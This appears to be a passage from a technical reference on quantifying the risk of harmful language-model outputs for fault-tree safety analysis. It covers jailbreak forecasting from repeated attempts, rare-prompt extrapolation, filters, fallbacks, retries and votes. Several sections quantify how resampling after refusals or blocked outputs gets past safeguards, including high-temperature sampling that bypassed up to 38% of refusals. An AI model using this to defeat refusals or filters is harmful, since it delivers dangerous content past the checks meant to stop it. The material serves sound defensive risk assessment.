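The last step extends the power law from the measured point, so errors in b and departures from the Beta shape affect the forecast less. For the spread population, F(100) is 0.217 and a is 0.1, so the forecast is 1 − 0.783 × 0.1^0.1 = 0.378. The exact value is 0.373.

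Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using all twelve combinations of two models, two judges and three automated ways of generating attempts. For each request in each combination, they made 10,000 attempts to establish the true rates, then used a random sample of 100 of those attempts to forecast the result for 1,000.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the accuracy of the Beta-binomial forecast. The abstract reports a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the obvious method, but the introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66. The abstract is right, because the published results for the twelve combinations average to 1.66 and 12.04. A later passage gives 1.8 and 9.4 for the same numbers of attempts, without explaining the difference. By any of these figures, the forecast had less than a fifth of the obvious method's error.

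The average makes the forecasts look slightly better than they were. In five of the twelve combinations, the true rate at 1,000 attempts was above 98%, which left little room for error. In the other seven, the mean error was 2.3 points. The largest error was 6.05 points, where the forecast was 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, which is worse for a safety analysis than being too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge a tendency to underestimate.

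The Beta assumption passed Feng and colleagues' statistical tests in nine combinations, failed in two and was marginal in one. The marginal combination had the largest forecast error, but the two that failed had errors of only 0.5 and 2.3 points. The researchers suspect that the combinations that did not pass have an excess of requests that almost never or almost always fail.

These results also show why a single-attempt failure rate is a poor way to rank risks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, the fitted distributions imply that one method of generating attempts succeeded about 27% of the time on a single attempt and another about 15%. By 15 attempts, the second method had overtaken the first, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the first. The first method's fitted value of *a* was much smaller (0.16 against 0.37), so its success rate rose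 more slowly.

Feng and colleagues also use the formula to estimate how many attempts it takes to reach a given share of requests. Using data from 200 attempts per request, they predicted that reaching 95% would take 466 attempts in one combination, and the true number was 484. In two others, they predicted 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 320 and 223. They write that a small a means risk grows quickly with more attempts, but their formula implies the opposite. Under that formula, the spread population, with a = 0.1, would need about 100 trillion attempts to reach 95%.

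That last figure also shows the danger of extrapolating far beyond the data. With 100 attempts per prompt, a tester cannot tell p = 0.00001 from p = 0. The risk is almost the same for both values at 1,000 attempts but very different at a million. Feng and colleagues describe an extended model in which some share of prompts never fails, so the curve levels off, but estimating that share takes many attempts.

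In an appendix, they consider traffic in which only some requests try to get a harmful answer. If one request in five is such an attempt and all the attempts concern the same harmful request, 1,000 requests contain about 200 attempts, and the chance of at least one failure in the spread population is 27% instead of 37%. They also give a formula for the case where each attempt concerns a newly picked harmful request, but it leaves out the share of harmless requests. If four requests in five are harmless, the mean failure probability in the formula should be one-fifth as large.

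### Prompts that nobody has tested

Forecasting how risk grows with more attempts at the same prompts is a different problem from forecasting the worst prompt that will arrive after release. A test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss a kind of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 queries, even if the model fails on it every time.

This matters even for the first formula, which needs only the mean. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always fails and the others never do. The mean is 0.0001, and among 100,000 prompts a failure is practically certain. But a random test of 1,000 prompts would contain no failing prompt 90% of the time. The tester would then estimate the mean as zero, and repeating the same prompts would not change that estimate.

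In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples, to the per-prompt failure probability p. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three families that the theory allows. For such scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in nearly a straight line as that score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

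The line implies that the exponent of p shrinks by the same factor each time we consider prompts that are ten times rarer. Suppose one prompt in 100 has p above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has p above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. The method assumes that this pattern continues, so the exponent is 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000, which correspond to p of about 0.002 and 0.017. A test of 1,000 prompts, with no p much above 0.0001, can therefore be used to predict that a prompt with p near 0.02 may appear after release.

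Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances and tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions (the models before safety training). They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the largest p among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. They report that the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000.

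The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. One unusual prompt can greatly change a forecast that depends on ten data points.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. In a separate experiment, Jones and colleagues' forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further ahead they looked. An analyst would usually prefer overestimates to the simpler method's underestimates, unless the figure is so high that it makes the rest of the fault tree irrelevant.

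They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets a single answer, as in the first formula. Forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. The chance of at least one failure could be high even when no single prompt had a high p, because many small probabilities add up.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues computed the probability that the model would produce exactly one harmful sentence, which they had written for each substance. This takes a single run of the model per prompt, but it leaves out every other harmful answer, so the result can be far below p as this reference defines it. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts of the largest p were off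 by 0.17 on average and were right about whether it would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates of harm, which cover any answer the judge would flag. They used a simpler forecast. If G(t) is the share of test prompts with p at or below t, then the chance that at least one of n new prompts has p above t is

1 − G(t)ⁿ

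If 1% of the prompts in a test set have p above 0.1, for example, the chance of meeting at least one such prompt among 50 new ones is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. The formula does not extrapolate beyond the largest p in the test set. For any t above that value, G(t) is 1, so the forecast is zero however many prompts arrive. Angell and colleagues mention extreme-value theory as background but say their analysis doesn't rely on its limiting distributions.

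Their predictions matched the held-back prompts well, but the test was easy. They appear to have split individual paraphrases at random, so nearly every held-back prompt would have had close paraphrases in the test set. The held-back group was also only 2.3 times as large as the test set, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast for sets 10 to 900 times as large as their own test sets.

Both teams drew their test prompts and their "new" prompts from the same source, so neither tested what happens when the traffic changes after release. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or small trial releases, and updating the forecast as real requests come in. That should help with ordinary users, whose requests probably change slowly, but it helps less with people who study the model's answers and adjust their requests.

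### Attempts that affect each other

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that each attempt has the same failure probability whatever happened before. When that is false, a more general formula still holds:

P(at least one harmful answer) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

Here qᵢ is the probability that attempt i fails, given that all earlier attempts were safe. Products can break the assumption in several ways, some of which lower the risk.

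Conversation memory is the most common reason that repeated attempts are not independent. If a user asks again in the same conversation, the model receives the earlier request and its own refusal as part of the input, so the second attempt is a different prompt with its own failure probability p(x). The same is true if the product stores notes about a user and adds them to later conversations. Suppose the first attempt fails with probability 0.01. If the refusal makes the model more likely to refuse again, and each later attempt fails with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts is 1.9%. If repeated requests instead make the model more likely to comply, and each later attempt fails with probability 0.03, the chance is 25%. The formula for independent attempts gives 9.6% in both cases.

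It is hard to predict whether memory of earlier messages will raise or lower the risk for a given product. Angell and colleagues note that extending their method to conversations would require a model of how users respond to each answer. A tester could also treat a whole conversation as one attempt. If 1,000 simulated conversations of ten messages each contain no harmful answer, the rule of three puts the failure probability per conversation below 0.003 with 95% confidence, without assuming anything about how the messages within a conversation affect each other. The bound applies to real conversations only to the extent that the simulated users behave like real ones.

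Some products cache the answer to a prompt and return it to everyone who later sends the same text. A thousand identical requests then involve only one draw, so the chance of at least one harmful answer falls from 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ to p, the chance that a single draw is harmful. With p = 0.01, that is a drop from nearly 100% to 1%. But if the cached answer is harmful, all thousand users receive it, so the expected number of users who receive a harmful answer is still ten. If the product deletes cached answers after a day, a prompt that arrives steadily over ten days gets ten draws and a 9.6% chance of at least one harmful answer. Other caches save only the model's intermediate calculations for the prompt. The software still draws a new answer for each request, so the draws remain independent.

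Users who reword a request between attempts are usually more likely to get a harmful answer than users who resend the same text. In the earlier example, each request has 25 possible wordings, one of which fails with probability 0.25 while the others never fail. A user who picks one wording at random and sends it ten times has a 3.8% chance of getting a harmful answer, because 24 of the 25 wordings never fail. A user who picks a new wording at random for each attempt has a 9.6% chance. After 100 attempts, the chances are 4% and 63%.

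Feng and colleagues reworded the request on each attempt, so the p in their Beta distribution is an average over wordings of one request. Their curves probably rise faster than curves for resending a fixed text would, and an analyst shouldn't use their fitted values of a for software that resends a prompt unchanged.

Deliberate adaptation can raise the risk much more than random rewording. Suppose a user's first attempt has a 0.001 probability of producing a harmful answer, and the user learns enough from each refusal to double that probability on the next attempt. The tenth attempt then has a probability of 0.512, and the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten attempts is 72%, compared with 1% for ten independent attempts at the original prompt. Real users won't improve this steadily, but Angell and colleagues found that paraphrases alone could change p by several orders of magnitude,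 so users have plenty of room to improve.

The formula for different prompts also assumes that requests are independent, but requests from the same user may not be. Someone who sends one dangerous request is more likely than average to send another. Suppose 1% of users send only requests that fail with probability 0.5, and everyone else sends requests that never fail. The mean failure probability is 0.005. For ten requests from ten random users, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 4.9%, as the formula predicts. For ten requests from one random user, it is only 1.0%, because 99% of users never see a failure. The proof that using the mean failure probability overstates the average risk applies here too, with users in place of prompts.

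## Automatic retries, filters and votes

Software repeats requests too, often without the user knowing. It may resend a prompt because the connection dropped, a filter blocked the answer or the model refused. It may also draw several answers and choose among them. Extra draws can raise or lower the risk, depending on how the software uses them. Suppose it draws three answers to a prompt with p(x) = 0.1. The probability of harm is 0.271 if one harmful answer is enough to cause it, 0.028 if the software follows the majority, and 0.001 if the software acts only when all three answers agree.

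### Retries after a lost connection

The most common retries respond to failed calls rather than to the content of an answer. AWS's *Retries*, a page for programmers who use Amazon's cloud services, explains that calls sometimes fail because a connection drops, a server is briefly unhealthy or too many requests arrive at once, and that a second try after a short delay often works. Libraries for calling language models also retry after such errors by default. Google's Python library does so up to four times, according to Google Cloud's *Retry strategy*.

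If 2% of calls fail at random, three attempts cut the share of requests that get no answer from 2% to 0.0008%. The improvement is smaller during an outage, when the attempts tend to fail together. As long as the errors are unrelated to the answers, the user receives a single draw from the same distribution, so the probability of a harmful answer stays at p(x).

The model may produce more answers than the user sees. In *API Dashboard Shows More Requests Than Sent via Python SDK*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user found that the service had processed one request twice, generating a response each time. Another user explained that OpenAI's library resends a request after a timeout, and that a timeout means only that the answer didn't arrive. According to the library's instructions, quoted in the reply, it retries twice by default after certain errors. An analyst who counts harmful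 answers in the provider's logs may therefore include some that never reached anyone.

### Regenerating until a filter passes the answer

Suppose an output filter checks each answer, and the software draws a new one whenever the filter blocks. Let h be the probability that one attempt is harmful, which for a fixed prompt is p(x). Let d be the share of harmful answers that the filter catches, and f the share of safe answers that it blocks by mistake. We can find the probability that the user ends up with a harmful answer as follows:

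1. One attempt delivers a harmful answer with probability h(1 − d) and a safe one with probability (1 − h)(1 − f).
2. The sum of these, s, is the probability that the filter passes the answer. Otherwise the software tries again under the same conditions.
3. Harmful answers therefore make up the same share of delivered answers on every attempt, however many attempts it takes.

With no limit on the number of attempts, this gives

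delivered harm = h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

If the software gives up after R attempts, some requests get no answer, and the result is smaller:

delivered harm = [h(1 − d) / s] × [1 − (1 − s)^R]

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same pair of formulas for the probability of submitting a correct answer. With R = 1, the software stops at the first block and the formula reduces to h(1 − d). The next table uses a filter that catches 90% of harmful answers and blocks 1% of safe ones.

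| Harm per attempt, h | Stop at first block | Up to 3 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.000101 | 0.000101 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.476 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.271 | 1 |

Regenerating a blocked answer adds very little harm on a prompt that rarely leads to harm. At h = 0.001, about 1.1% of requests would get no answer if the software stopped at the first block, and nearly all of those blocks would be mistakes. Allowing two more attempts gets an answer for practically all of these requests and raises the delivered harm by only 1%. At h = 0.9, unlimited attempts make the delivered harm five times as high as stopping at the first block would. If every answer to the prompt is harmful, unlimited attempts always end with a harmful answer getting past the filter, on the tenth attempt on average.

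The mean failure probability is therefore not enough to predict delivered harm. If the software stops at the first block, all three example populations deliver harm with probability 0.001. With unlimited attempts, the probability rises to 0.00102 for the uniform population, 0.00112 for the spread one and 0.01 for the all-or-nothing one, which is the same as it would be without a filter.

These figures assume that the filter catches the same share of harmful answers on every prompt, which is false if the filter is weak on the same prompts as the model. They also assume that the filter has something new to judge on each attempt. A filter that reads only the prompt will normally give the same verdict each time, so resending the same text does not help.

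### When to stop

A block is evidence that the prompt is dangerous. Suppose 99% of prompts never lead to harm and the other 1% have h = 0.9, with the same filter as before. The probability that the prompt is dangerous rises from 1% to 45% after one block and to 98.5% after two.

The second attempt is therefore far more useful than the third. Per 10,000 requests, a second attempt delivers about 98 answers to harmless prompts that the filter had wrongly blocked, along with 7 harmful answers. A third attempt delivers one more answer to a harmless prompt and 6 more harmful answers. Whether even the second attempt is worthwhile depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with leaving a user without an answer.

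Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in computer code. They studied software that keeps generating solutions to a programming task until one passes a set of tests, and used a larger set of tests to identify wrong solutions that had passed. In their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Llama solves the easy tasks 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones.

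With those values, a solution that passes on the first attempt is wrong 16% of the time. This rises to 42% on the second attempt and 58% on the third, because most of the tasks still unsolved by then are hard. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the software should stop after two attempts. In direct measurements that counted a wrong solution as doing four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. If wrong solutions do enough harm, it is best to make no attempts at all.

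Unlimited attempts also don't turn a weak model into a strong one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows mathematically that, even with a filter that never blocks a correct answer, a less capable model's passing answers are more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they had.

### Sending the request to another model

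Some products respond to a block by switching models. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, several recent Claude models include safety classifiers that can decline a request, and developers can usually still get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model. Anthropic also offers an option to do this automatically, so that Claude Opus 4.8 takes over when Claude Fable 5's classifiers block a turn.

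In this arrangement, the delivered harm for a fixed prompt is

h₁(1 − d₁) + b₁ × g₂

where b₁ is the probability that the first model's filter blocks, and g₂ is the probability that the second model delivers a harmful answer, after any filter of its own. For the prompt with h = 0.9, the first term is 0.09 and b₁ is 0.811. If the second model delivers harm with probability 0.02, the total is 0.106, only slightly more than if the software had stopped. If g₂ is 0.5, the total is 0.496. Everything depends on how the second model handles the prompts that the first model's filter blocks, and its average over all traffic says little about that.

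The rate of false blocks also depends on the subject. As of September 2026, Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest for the classifiers covering biology, attempts to copy a model's abilities (distillation) and the development of frontier language models. Other things being equal, a block in one of those categories is stronger evidence of a dangerous prompt than a block in another category.

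A tester has to know which model answered, or the estimate of p(x) will mix results from two models. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, records this, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

### Retrying after a refusal

A product might also retry when the model itself refuses. This is much riskier than retrying after a filter blocks an output, because on a dangerous prompt the refusals are the safe answers. Software that discards them and keeps sampling selects for compliance.

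Let r be the probability of a refusal, and suppose no refusal is harmful. With up to R attempts,

delivered harm = h × (1 − r^R) / (1 − r)

and with no limit it is h / (1 − r), the share of non-refusals that are harmful. In the toy example with the 5-point gap, the compliant opening had probability 0.0067 and led to harm 60% of the time. Software that retries whenever an answer opens with a refusal delivers harm with probability 0.012 if it makes three attempts and 0.039 if it makes ten. With no limit the probability is 0.6, about 150 times the original p(x) of 0.0041.

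A retry rule based on refusals can push the delivered harm far above h, the level without a filter, but a filter that blocks harmful answers more often than safe ones keeps the harm at or below h, however many attempts it allows.

Such retries can help because models sometimes refuse harmless requests. Suppose a model refuses an ordinary medical question 20% of the time and gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001. Allowing up to three attempts cuts the share of users who get only refusals from 20% to 0.8%, but raises the probability of a harmful answer to 0.000124. However, the software can't easily distinguish this question from a dangerous one, because it receives only a refusal in both cases.

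Such a rule could often get past a refusal. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, sampling ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 2 got past the refusal for up to 38.2% of refused prompts, although some of the resulting answers would be welcome.

The standard libraries are unlikely to retry refusals unless a developer asks them to, because a refusal counts as a normal response. Anthropic states this explicitly for refusals by its classifiers. Strands Agents' *Retry Strategies*, the documentation of a framework for building AI agents, describes a default that retries only when the provider is limiting traffic, but it also shows developers how to check the model's response and trigger a retry. Developers may also retry refusals by accident. A program that needs answers in a fixed data format and retries whenever it can't read one will treat a refusal written in ordinary prose as a formatting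 error.

### Agents that leave their earlier actions in place

An AI agent is a program in which a model writes text and takes actions, such as sending emails or changing database records. If an attempt ends in an error, the agent may start again, but its earlier actions remain unless something undoes them, so harm done in a failed attempt still counts.

Suppose each attempt does harm with probability h and ends in an error with probability e, and the agent makes at most R attempts. The expected number of harmful attempts is

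h × (1 + e + e² + … + e^(R − 1))

With h = 0.01, e = 0.3 and R = 3, this is 0.0139, which is an upper bound on the probability of at least one harmful attempt. The formula holds even if harm and errors tend to occur in the same attempt, but only if one attempt doesn't affect the next. An agent that starts again from a half-finished change may have a higher or lower h.

Retrying can also do damage when every attempt is correct. If an agent issues a refund and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, trying again gives the customer a second refund. The *Retry policy* of OpenClaw, another agent framework, addresses this by retrying only the current step instead of the whole task, and by aiming not to duplicate operations whose effect changes when they run twice. Operations without this problem, such as the database query that looked up the order, can be retried safely.

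### Success in any run and success in every run

Studies of agents now often run each task several times and report pass@k and pass^k as well as the average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines pass@k as the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and pass^k as the probability that all k succeed. For a task with success probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ and pass^k is qᵏ.

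*Claw-Eval* (2026) treats pass@k and pass^k as upper and lower bounds on performance. If every failure causes damage, an analyst building a fault tree needs the probability of at least one failure in k attempts, which is 1 − pass^k. If failed attempts are harmless and the software can recognise a success, the analyst needs the probability that all k attempts fail, which is 1 − pass@k.

The two measures are closer together when the probability of success varies between tasks. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on 75% of tasks and 0.8 on the rest, an average of 0.35. In three runs, it succeeds at least once on 61% of tasks and every time on 13%. If every task had a success probability of 0.35, the figures would be 73% and 4%.

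In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of runs and completed 47.53% of tasks every time. If its success probability had been the same on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them every time, so its failures must have been heavily concentrated on particular tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, succeeded in 51.70% of runs. It completed 89.35% of tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time, so its failures were spread over far more tasks.

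Retries might not rescue most of Qwen's failures in live use, because the researchers reset the database before each run and a live agent usually has no such reset. In the study, no attempt had to deal with what an earlier one had left behind. The researchers also found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had changed something, so an agent that retries only after an error would leave those failures uncorrected. In about 10% of failed runs, averaged over models, the agent had successfully made a change that did not meet the task's requirements, for example by updating the wrong record. Not every failure of this kind is harmful, and the study did not measure harm separately.

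Other studies also find both scattered and repeated failures. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports scores two to three times higher when one success in three runs is enough than when all three runs must succeed. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, GPT-6 Astra had the same score on both measures for one group of tasks. It must have either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three on each of those tasks, so retries would not have fixed any of the failures in that test.

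Reporting only the two extremes hides how many tasks lie between them. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent always, sometimes or never completes. Retries can help only with tasks the agent sometimes completes, and the number of successes on each task shows how much they can help.

### Majority votes

A majority vote reduces risk on some prompts and increases it on others. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question three times, one answer is harmful, and the software follows the majority. The result is harmful if two or three of the answers are, which for a fixed prompt has probability

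3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

The difference from a single answer is

(3p² − 2p³) − p = −p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

A majority vote over three independent samples lowers a prompt's failure probability p when p is below one half and raises it when p is above one half. For example, voting cuts a failure probability of 0.1 to 0.028 but raises 0.6 to 0.648 and 0.9 to 0.972.

The next table compares the majority rule with the two extremes when software draws three answers to one prompt.

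| The result is harmful if | Uniform | Spread | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| any answer is harmful | 0.0297 | 0.0272 | 0.01 |
| at least two are | 0.0003 | 0.0027 | 0.01 |
| all three are | 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

An analyst who knew only the mean and assumed that every prompt had p = 0.01 would expect voting to make the system about 34 times safer. Voting actually makes it less than four times safer for the spread population and no safer for the all-or-nothing population. Larger votes don't help with prompts that always fail.

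Adding votes can raise the average failure probability. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) shows that extra votes help on easy queries and hurt on hard ones, so for some mixtures performance first improves and then declines. Suppose 60% of prompts have p = 0.1 and 40% have p = 0.55. A single answer fails with probability 0.28 on average, and a majority of three with probability 0.247. As the number of votes grows, the probability approaches 0.40, because the vote is almost always wrong on the second group.

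*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two families of small models on the 198 hard multiple-choice science questions of GPQA Diamond and found that majority voting backfired on 56.6% of the questions for one family and 65.7% for the other. When there are more than two options, a wrong answer can win even if the model gives it less than half the time, as long as it is the most common. The paper also tried using agreement among the answers to decide when to vote, but this changed accuracy by no more than 0.002 compared with always using 64 votes.

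A vote can also discard correct answers that the model produced. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a correct answer at least once on 98% of problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, but its majority vote was right on only about 43%. These studies show how voting affects correctness on hard questions, but they don't measure how often a model favours a harmful answer.

Long written answers rarely match word for word, so the software needs another way to decide which ones agree. It could sort them into refusals and compliant answers and return one from the larger group, but three compliant answers might include one harmful answer and two safe ones. The formula then gives the probability of a harmful majority, and the text returned also depends on which of the three answers the software picks.

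Product designers can also run the filter several times and take a majority vote. If each check independently has a 10% chance of missing a harmful answer, a majority of three checks misses only 2.8%. But suppose one harmful answer in seven gets past the filter 70% of the time, and the filter always catches the rest. A single check still misses 10%, while a majority of three misses 11.2%. Iyengar shows that, with unlimited attempts, extra checks increase the harmful share of delivered answers exactly when they raise the pass rate of harmful answers by a larger factor than that of safe ones. With model judges, the equivalent condition for wrong answers held on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. On MATH-500, a third of wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges.

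Software can also score several answers and deliver the highest-scoring one. Iyengar shows that, as the number of candidates grows, the delivered answer becomes typical of the answers with the very highest scores. If half of the answers with the top safety score are harmful, the probability of harm approaches 0.5, even if harmful answers are rare overall. A designer who plans to choose the best of 100 answers should therefore check the scorer's mistakes at the top of its range, because its average error rate is a poor guide to them.

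## Entering the model's failure in a fault tree

An analyst can't tell from the mean failure probability how likely a prompt that has just failed is to fail again, or whether harmful answers tend to come from prompts on which a filter is weak. A fault tree may need both pieces of information. The analyst can supply them by splitting the basic event into the arrival of a request of a given kind and the model's failure given a request of that kind.

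### A tree with two kinds of request

Suppose a product receives mostly ordinary requests and a few sensitive ones, which touch on something dangerous. An output filter, the checker, screens each answer. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Ordinary | Sensitive | Average over requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 99.9% | 0.1% | |
| Model gives a harmful answer | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |
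| Checker misses a harmful answer | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05035 |

The top event is "harmful text reaches a user". An OR gate below it has one branch for each kind of request, and each branch is an AND gate over three events: a request of that kind arrives, the model answers it harmfully, and the checker misses the harmful answer. The sensitive branch has probability 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.4, or 8 per million requests. The ordinary branch has probability 0.999 × 0.00001 × 0.05, or 0.5 per million. No request belongs to both kinds, so the OR gate adds the two probabilities, for a total of 8.5 per million.

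An analyst who has only the averages would multiply 0.00003 by 0.05035 and get 1.5 per million, which is less than a fifth of the right answer. Both averages are correct, but the 5% miss rate is an average over all requests. Two thirds of the model's harmful answers come from sensitive requests, where the checker is worst at catching them.

The error grows with each additional event that depends on the kind of request. Suppose the top event also requires the user to act on the harmful text, which happens 1% of the time after an ordinary request and 30% of the time after a sensitive one. The correct total is then 2.4 per million, and multiplying the three averages gives a figure about 150 times too low.

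An analyst can keep one number per event by using the checker's miss rate on the harmful answers that this model gives in real traffic. That rate is 28%, and 0.00003 × 0.28 again gives about 8.5 per million. But the 28% depends on the model and the traffic as much as on the checker. If better training cut the model's failure probability on sensitive requests from 0.02 to 0.002, the true total would fall to 1.3 per million, but an analyst who kept the old 28% would calculate 3.4. With the two-part event, the analyst only has to update the failure probability. Similarly, if the share of sensitive requests doubles to 0.2%, the analyst can calculate the new total of 16.5 per million without testing the model again.

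The layout of the tree also matters. An analyst could put "the model fails" and "the checker misses" under a single AND gate and divide each into an ordinary and a sensitive part. That tree is valid, but "a sensitive request arrives" appears in it twice, and both appearances refer to the same request. Software that treats them as two separate events will multiply the averages and return 1.5 per million.

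### When the mean is enough

A single mean failure probability gives the right result if the software draws one answer per prompt and no other event in the tree depends on the prompt. If the only other event is that a monitoring server is down, which has probability 0.02 whatever the request, the AND gate gives exactly 0.02 times the mean failure probability. The spread of p(x) makes no difference because p(x) enters the calculation only once, multiplied by a constant. Many simple products meet these conditions, and modeling two kinds of request separately for them would add work without changing the result.

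When prompts repeat, the model's mean failure rate over all answers still gives the expected number of harmful answers, but not the chance of at least one. The mean is also not enough to calculate the combined failure probability of the model and a checker, second model or human reviewer that is more likely to fail on some prompts than others.

### Eckhardt and Lee's two programs

Software engineers had the same problem in the 1980s. To make critical programs more reliable, they asked separate teams to write the same program and ran the versions side by side, hoping the versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why it was unrealistic to expect independence even if the teams never spoke to each other.

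They imagine the whole population of programs that such teams might write. Let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x. Later authors call θ(x) the difficulty of the input. The argument takes three steps:

1. For a fixed input x, each of two separately written programs fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. The input is itself a random pick from the inputs that users send, so the chance that both programs fail is the mean of θ² over those inputs.
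3. The mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance.

In one line,

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

A variance cannot be negative, so the chance of a double failure is at least the square of the mean. The two are equal only if θ has the same value for practically every input. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, because a tail on the first coin makes the second condition more likely.

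The gap can be far larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which 99% of demands cause no program to fail, and the remaining 1% consists of four demands that cause between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A single program fails with probability 0.0058. Squaring that gives 0.000034 for two programs failing together, but the true probability is 0.0037, about a hundred times higher, because when the first program fails, the demand is almost certainly one of the four hard ones.

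Eckhardt and Lee also considered larger groups of programs that decide by majority vote. In their main example, which is hypothetical, a single version fails with probability 0.0002. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the group's failure probability below one in a billion. With the variation in input difficulty they assumed, it takes seventeen. They point out that putting the average failure probability into the independence formula amounts to assuming that every input is equally difficult.

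Experiments have supported the general result. Littlewood and colleagues describe one by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Extra versions still helped, as groups of three that decided by majority were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups did worse than some single versions.

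### Where the chance lies

The mean of θ² has the same form as the mean of p², the chance that two answers to one prompt are both harmful. But in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the randomness comes from which program the team happened to write, and a given program either always or never fails on a given input. With a sampled language model, the program is fixed and the randomness comes from drawing each answer.

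The formula is easier to use for language models than for the software it was written for. Littlewood and colleagues warn that Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over programs that might have been written, so it does not describe any particular pair. Two actual programs might fail on different inputs and so never fail together, even if pairs often do on average. For a language model, the mean of p² is an average over prompts only, so it applies directly to the deployed model.

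Difficulty is also nearly impossible to measure in the original setting. An engineer would need many independently written programs to estimate θ(x) for one input, whereas a tester can estimate p(x) by sending the same prompt repeatedly. Eckhardt and Lee also had to assume that separate teams' programs are independent for any fixed input, but an operator can nearly guarantee independent draws by using a fresh seed for each request.

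### When the two parts differ

A checker is not a second copy of the model, so Eckhardt and Lee's formula doesn't quite fit it. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs written by different methods, for example in different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, and, as Littlewood and colleagues set it out,

P(both fail) = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

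The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If the two methods are the same, it equals the variance, which is Eckhardt and Lee's case. It is zero if either function is constant, so a mean is enough when nothing else in the tree depends on the prompt. It can also be negative, and then the pair is safer than it would be if the two methods failed independently.

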